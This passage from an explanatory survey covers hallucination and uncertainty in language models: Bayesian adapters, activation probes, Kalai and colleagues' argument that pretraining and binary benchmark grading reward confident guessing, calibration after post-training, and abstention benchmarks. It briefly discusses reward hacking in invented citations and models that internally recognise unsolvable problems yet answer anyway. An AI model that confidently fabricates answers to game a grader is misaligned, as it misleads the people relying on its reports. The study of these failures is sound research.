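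These calculations are still demanding. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the method for using a lot of memory and needing a backward pass through the network for each prediction. Other methods avoid the curvature calculation. BLoB, which *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) describes as pioneering, gives each entry of A its own Gaussian distribution. *BaLoRA* (2026) adds noise to each weight in A, scaled by the weight's size and by a factor that depends on the input. The average prediction then takes no more computation than with an ordinary adapter, though measuring the spread still takes extra.

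An adapter's posterior covers only what the model learned in fine-tuning. If W₀ encodes a false birthday for someone who never appears in the fine-tuning data, the sampled models may well all give the same wrong date. Ensembles whose members share most of their weights have the same weakness. Applying Bayesian methods to all of pretraining would address this in principle, but *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* describes the advantages as unclear, because pretraining datasets are so large and pretrained models already seem reasonably well calibrated.

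### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's activations whether the model's answer is wrong. It needs only one answer, so it takes much less computation than sampling ten, but it has to be trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether it still works on questions that differ from those in its training examples.

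*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested probes and more elaborate activation-based detectors on Llama models. The elaborate detectors had no clear advantage over simple linear probes. Outside their training distribution, both performed close to chance, even on another question-answering task with a similar structure. The paper concludes that the detectors rely on cues specific to one task or dataset.

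Other studies found that probes transferred well, but they varied the prompt style or the model instead. In *HACK* (2025), which studies errors that models make despite having the right knowledge, linear probes trained with one style of prompt came within 5% of the performance of probes trained with the style used in the test. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented entities in long texts. Probes trained on one of its five models also detected errors in text from the other four, and those trained on larger models did best.

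*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) varied both the model and the task. Its detector, trained on mathematical answers from GPT-4o-mini, also worked on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, though those from Gemini 2.0 Flash were harder. Its results on code led the researchers to call for training on a broader range of errors. These studies suggest that a new task reduces a detector's performance more than a new prompt style or model does. Outlier exposure has a similar limit, since it works best for novelties that resemble its training examples.

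Scores developed for image classifiers can work without labelled errors. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) adapts two of them, including fDBD, by treating the choice of the next token as classification. On questions that invite common misconceptions, both were competitive with other methods that use a single answer, but the test used only one small model, Llama-3.2-3B.

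### Why pretraining leads to false answers

Kalai and colleagues argue that some confident errors result from the way developers train and grade language models. They first argue that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would lead to errors even if the training text contained no falsehoods.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible but false ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier of validity if one accepts every response to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false responses. Suppose one tests this classifier on a mixture of half training text and half falsehoods picked at random from E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

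error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 is easiest to see for a falsehood that the classifier accepts. Each such falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The classifier's other mistakes are valid responses that it rejects because the model gives them too little probability. δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted responses and their total probability in the training text. If δ is small, the model must give rejected responses about as much probability as the training text does. The valid responses among them have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to falsehoods.

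If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, no classifier can distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so the model must often write a wrong one. The expected error rate is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once, which is a standard estimate of the chance that the next fact is not in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions.

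The exact theorem subtracts further terms, including (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The bound therefore approaches 20% only with a very large amount of data.

A model could avoid these errors by always writing "I don't know", but then δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it rewards a model for matching the probabilities in the text. This match is an unusual sense of calibration, because a model that doesn't guess unknown birthdays fails to match text full of birthdays, even though its stated confidence could agree perfectly with its accuracy.

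### Grading that rewards guesses

After pretraining, developers adjust the model in a stage called post-training, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are graded works against this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used such grading.

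Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answers slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but it often declines to answer and makes many fewer errors. The o4-mini model answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong.

Their proposal is to state a confidence target t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a probability p of being right, answering is worth

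p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, so answering is worth 0.2 points at 80% confidence and −0.2 at 70%. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but the formula gives 3, as the 2026 article has it.)

In the test with four models, the consistency check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

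### Replies to the argument

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of invented references, accepts the argument but points out that it doesn't separate a model's inability to recall a fact from its incentive to answer anyway. The paper proposes to separate these causes by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with unanswerable ones. The SimpleQA test doesn't separate them either, because it shows that different grading would favour a different system, but not how much existing grading has contributed to hallucination.

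Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, doubts that companies would adopt the remedy. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, he argues that measuring uncertainty could greatly increase costs, and that users would leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" even 30% of the time. His objection is economic and does not refute the statistical argument. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely specify how confident an answer must be, so a benchmark that does is less like ordinary use.

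Others think no change in grading could be enough to eliminate hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match every computable truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". The two claims are compatible because Xu and colleagues' proof concerns answering everything correctly, while Kalai and colleagues allow the system to decline.

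### Calibration after post-training

The best-known evidence on how post-training affects calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. The pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine more recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They call their review illustrative rather than complete, but it suggests that little evidence has been published on the calibration of the models people now use.

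*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of when language models should be calibrated over the meanings of their answers. If 70% of a calibrated model's sampled answers share a meaning, that meaning should be right about 70% of the time. According to the theory, pretrained models should be calibrated in this way on familiar kinds of data, provided that they can predict from the question alone how their answers will be distributed. Step-by-step reasoning can break this condition, because the model may not be able to predict its likely answer until it has worked through the problem. The theory doesn't guarantee good calibration after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule it out.

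The reward may explain much of the damage to calibration. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can reward a model for confidently making up an answer rather than admitting that it does not know. With a different reward, reinforcement learning can improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) constructed the reward from the model's own token-level confidence, which improved both calibration and accuracy in poorly calibrated models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

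### Declining to answer

A model can also show uncertainty by abstaining, or declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that warrant abstention, such as those with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that this training emphasises.

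A model that fails to abstain may still contain the information it needs to do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to indicate this in their answers. In feature collapse, by contrast, a classifier discards the information a detector would need. The finding also suggests that training could improve abstention without giving the model new knowledge. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, declines to answer often enough on SimpleQA to avoid many of o4-mini's errors, so reasoning and abstention are compatible.
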